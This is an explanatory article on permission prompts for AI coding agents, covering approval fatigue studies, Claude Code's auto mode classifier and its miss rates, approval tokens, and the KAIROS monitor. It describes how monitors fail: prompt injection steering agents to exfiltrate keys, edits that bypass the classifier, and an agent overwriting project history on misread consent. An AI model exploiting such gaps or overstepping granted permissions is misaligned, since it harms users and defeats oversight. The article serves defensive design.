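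Suppose the coding agent's tests fail because a data file is missing, and the error message gives an address for downloading it. The address isn't on the allowlist, so the agent asks for permission to connect. Whether approval is safe depends on how carefully the approver checks the request, whether the request accurately describes what will happen, how long the permission lasts, and how much the agent or an attacker can influence the decision.

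### How carefully people look

Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but required the user's approval before every write, shell command and network connection. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them. Anthropic's later article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the figure as 97%.

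Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. An experiment in the same article gives better evidence. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to work on code in a prepared environment, and once in each session it replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so people with something to lose might refuse more often, but that doesn't explain why the rate fell during a session.

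Asking users for approval less often should therefore help, and the operating-system sandbox cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting works only if the user notices the problem in time, and it can't bring back a file that the agent has already sent.

Independent studies also suggest that the attention people give to approvals is limited. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of these, 64% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, most commonly access to the internet, outside services or connected tools (36%). The rate was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. It was higher among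 developers who had heard of a security incident or a worrying practice (70%) than among those who hadn't (43%). These are self-reports from an unrepresentative sample, but they give little reason to expect that telling developers about the risks will be enough to make them review actions closely.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code submitted by AI agents. These reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest, while their comments on the code fell by 22%. Over the same months, the approval rate for human-written code in the same projects declined. Yu and colleagues couldn't rule out that the agents' code had improved. Reviewing finished code is also a different task from answering a permission prompt.

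Research on older software shows that the kind of warning matters too. In 2012 Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of people paid attention to an Android app's permissions while installing it. A year later, Devdatta Akhawe and Felt reported that Chrome users clicked through 70% of warnings about a website's security certificate, while Firefox users clicked through about a third. Most users of both browsers heeded warnings about malware and phishing. Certificate warnings were probably easier to ignore because they were usually false alarms, as most permission prompts are.

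### What the prompt leaves out

A careful approver can still lack the information needed to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of 290 reports about agents and files partly to problems with user review. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on files (a few reports involved both). Even a short command can be hard to judge, because it may start a script whose contents the prompt doesn't show.

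In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) studied cases where the action that runs differs from the one the user approved, with no attacker involved. In one, a developer approves an exact command that records changes in a project's version history. A script in the project runs before each such command and adds other changed files, so the record includes a file the developer meant to leave out. This happened in 9 of 20 runs with Claude Code.

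Wang's proposed remedy is a token that software outside the model issues after an approval:

token = Hₖ(person, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope, expiry)

H is a keyed hash, as in a macaroon, and the approval process never gives the agent the key k. If another agent or a later session uses the approval, the values no longer match and the software rejects the call. When Wang applied the token to 118 recorded runs, it blocked every case of these two kinds. It blocked almost none of the approved commands that had unexpected effects, because every value in the token still matched. The study is a working draft on one product, in environments built to produce the failures, so its rates don't show how common those failures are.

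A sandbox helps with the cases that the token misses, since it limits what a command can do regardless of its text. An approval that takes a command out of the sandbox removes this protection in the cases where the user knows least about the command's effects.

### How long a yes lasts

Many products let a user approve an action once and allow it from then on. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that this reduces interruptions by silently widening what the system trusts. According to Anthropic, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a standing rule for shell commands by June 2026. Many of these rules allowed any script in a language such as Python, which is close to allowing everything.

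NVIDIA recommends asking for approval every time an action would break the isolation rules, and considers one approval for many runs inadequate. With a single-use grant, the software removes the permission as soon as the approved call has run. The grant should specify the exact call, since an injected request could otherwise use it up. An expiring grant suits an agent that needs the same address repeatedly for an hour, but anyone steering the agent can also use the grant during that hour.

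Shorter grants lead to more prompts, so users give each one less attention. NVIDIA recommends letting routine work inside the workspace proceed without asking, so that approval is a rare fallback. It also recommends company-wide lists of forbidden files and destinations that no user's approval can override, so a tired user's mistake can widen the agent's access only up to a fixed maximum.

A permission can also stay in force after the conditions under which the user granted it have changed. Anthropic warns that a tool running on someone else's server can change its behaviour after the user approves it, whereas a user can inspect a locally installed tool and keep the same version.

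### Settings that took effect before consent

Approval gives no protection if the action happens first. Claude Code used to run hooks from a project's settings before showing the trust prompt, so a developer who copied a project only to review a proposed change could trigger them just by opening it. Claude Code now reads the settings only after the user accepts the prompt.

Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project, loading its configuration and accepting connections from the same computer as cautiously as a request from the internet. The corrected order still relies on the user's answer. If a product saves that answer, the answer may also cover settings added to the project later, unless the product prompts the user again when the settings change.

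### Claude Code's auto mode

Because people approve so many actions, Anthropic's auto mode gives most of the decisions to a classifier, here a language model that sorts actions into "allow" and "block". By November 2026, interactive sessions started in this mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the procedure:

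1. File reads, searches and actions covered by the user's narrow standing rules run at once. Auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to permit almost any program.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, because the user can review them later in the version history.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. A quick first pass leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the model reasons through the case before deciding.
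4. After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops and asks the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but neither the agent's explanations nor the output of its tools. Text on a hostile web page and the agent's arguments for its own request therefore can't reach the classifier directly. An attacker can still influence the tool calls, but they leave much less room for persuasion. But the classifier sometimes can't determine where a detail came from, such as whether the agent looked up a job's number or invented it.

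Published miss rates vary widely with the test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent evaluation, reports the highest. Its tasks made clear what the user wanted but not how far the action was permitted to go.

| Test | Dangerous actions that auto mode missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 generated attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands from the study of 1,053 testers | 11% |
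| 52 real actions in which an agent went too far | 17% |
| Ambiguous tasks, with 253 actions that changed something | 81% |

Auto mode's often-quoted catch rate of 83% comes from 52 real actions, of which it missed nine. With a sample that small, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because it came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff.

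In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's history. The tasks Ji and colleagues wrote concentrate on this weakness, which helps explain their much higher figure. In addition, 36.8% of the actions were edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier. Agents often fell back on such edits when the expected command wasn't available, much as Gemini CLI's agent turned to the shell. Of the 160 actions the classifier did check, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Anthropic has changed the classifier since that test in April 2026.

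Anthropic's commissioned test probably overstates how well auto mode protects against prompt injection. In the test, run by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Anthropic models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode or other added safeguards, so the test shows little about what the classifier contributes. Willison asked for more independent confirmation. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an agent from following setup instructions that name a malicious package, since agents routinely install packages.

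### The classifier and the trusted computing base

If the classifier alone decides whether a command may run with the user's full rights, the policy holds only when the classifier judges correctly. The trusted computing base then includes a learned component again, which nobody can verify in Anderson's sense. The same is true of a human approver, and the tester study suggests that the model is much better than a person at spotting an obviously dangerous command.

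Asking both would have helped very little in that study. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers refused only six of those it let through. But the commands were not attempts to fool the classifier. An attacker who finds a weakness in the classifier could use it against many users, because every installation with that classifier has the same weaknesses, whereas people differ in the mistakes they make.

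The case for auto mode is strongest when it can only take permissions away. Suppose fixed rules outside the model limit what the agent may do, and the classifier can refuse actions within that limit. If the classifier wrongly approves an action, the agent is still at least as confined as it would be without the classifier, and a wrong refusal only delays the work. Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

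### Separating the requester from the approver

Businesses faced a similar problem with their own staff long before agents. David Clark and David Wilson argued in 1987 that commercial computer security was largely about preventing fraud and error, and that a main method was separation of duty. For example, one employee orders goods, another records their arrival and a third authorises the payment. An employee who invents an order can't get it paid without help from the others. Clark and Wilson also required that whoever certifies a procedure be unable to run it.

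An agent that requests a permission must not supply the approval or all the evidence for it. A helper that the agent created is a poor approver, because the agent writes the helper's instructions. A second model that reads the same web page as the agent may be misled by the same text. An administrator who examines the requested file independently is a better but slower approver.

The software also has to connect the approval to the right action. The test set in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) includes 31 attacks on this connection, such as changing a file after it is approved, forging an approval or reusing an old one.

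An agent that operates the user's screen might click the approval button itself, and malicious software on the laptop might change the text beside it. Approval on a separate device, such as a phone, addresses both problems, though it won't make a tired user more attentive. European rules for online payments require banks to show the customer the amount and the payee and to generate a code valid only for those details. An agent's operator could similarly show the user a network address and make the approval valid only for that address, provided that the phone gets the address from the software that enforces the limit.

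### Holding effects until a check is possible

An approver usually has to decide before seeing any consequences. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, describe a monitor that can postpone the decision. The agent runs in a small virtual machine, and every change to the project's files and every network request has to pass the monitor outside it. For each one, the monitor has three choices:

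- It refuses whatever the operator's policy forbids.
- It releases an action if the values that steer it, such as a recipient's address, come from a trusted source and the destination may receive the data.
- It defers everything else, and where possible holds the action while the agent carries on.

The monitor works much like an edit automaton. It writes held file changes to a temporary copy that only the agent can see. It stops held requests at a proxy and gives the agent a placeholder reply. Suppose an attacker's guide leads the agent to add a hook to the project. The monitor holds the change, the agent continues, and the hook runs and tries to send out a private key. The policy blocks that request. The decision-maker, a person or a language model, now has evidence that the hook is malicious and discards it.

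Some actions can't be held for a later decision. An agent that requests a web page, for example, needs the contents before it can continue, so the decision has to come before the request is sent. Kairos also doesn't hold the text of the agent's replies to its user.

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, Kairos cut the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of harmless tasks, about the same as without a defence (82.7%). When the monitor refused everything it would otherwise have deferred, the agent completed only 42.7%. Postponing decisions worked less well on open-ended tasks, where later steps often depend on postponed ones. The agent completed 37.1% of these tasks under attack, against 55.5% with no defence. On a benchmark whose attacks adapt to the defence, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. They succeeded on tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document,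 and the decision-maker treated the document's instructions as the user's own.

All three benchmarks used simulated tools, so they tested the decisions but not the virtual machine. Hempel and colleagues ran each configuration once.

In Kairos, the decision-maker can release only actions the policy deferred, and it can never reverse a refusal. Hempel and colleagues therefore leave it out of the trusted computing base for the guarantee that nothing gets past the monitor. Whether the monitor releases the right actions still depends on the decision-maker, especially under a policy with few outright refusals, and the policies in the tests had none.

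### The request for a new address

The coding agent's request for the data file would go differently under each arrangement:

| Arrangement | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses "always allow" | The address joins the allowlist | The agent can later upload files there without asking |
| The developer gives a single-use grant | The agent may make one download from the exact address | The developer may not notice that an attacker supplied the address |
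| The developer approves on a phone | The phone shows the address that the proxy will contact | The developer may approve out of habit |
| An administrator decides | The administrator checks the file and puts a copy on the package server | The agent has to wait |
| Auto mode decides | The classifier compares the request with the developer's messages | It doesn't receive the error message that contained the address |
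| Kairos decides | The address has no trusted source, so the decision-maker rules before the request leaves | The error message may persuade the decision-maker |

Auto mode's classifier never receives the error message, which protects the classifier from hostile text but also keeps it from seeing where the address came from. Kairos shows its decision-maker the message, labelled with its source. This gives the decision-maker better evidence but also more exposure to the attacker's text.

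For a single file, the administrator's copy is the safest option because the agent gains no new connection. If the work can't wait, a single-use grant for one download is a reasonable second choice. The proxy should send no credentials and contact only the exact address the developer confirmed, since an agent can hide data in a web address. The downloaded file should stay in the sandbox, labeled as untrusted. If requests arrive several times a day, the developer will probably stop reading them, and the administrator would do better to add commonly needed files to the package server in advance.
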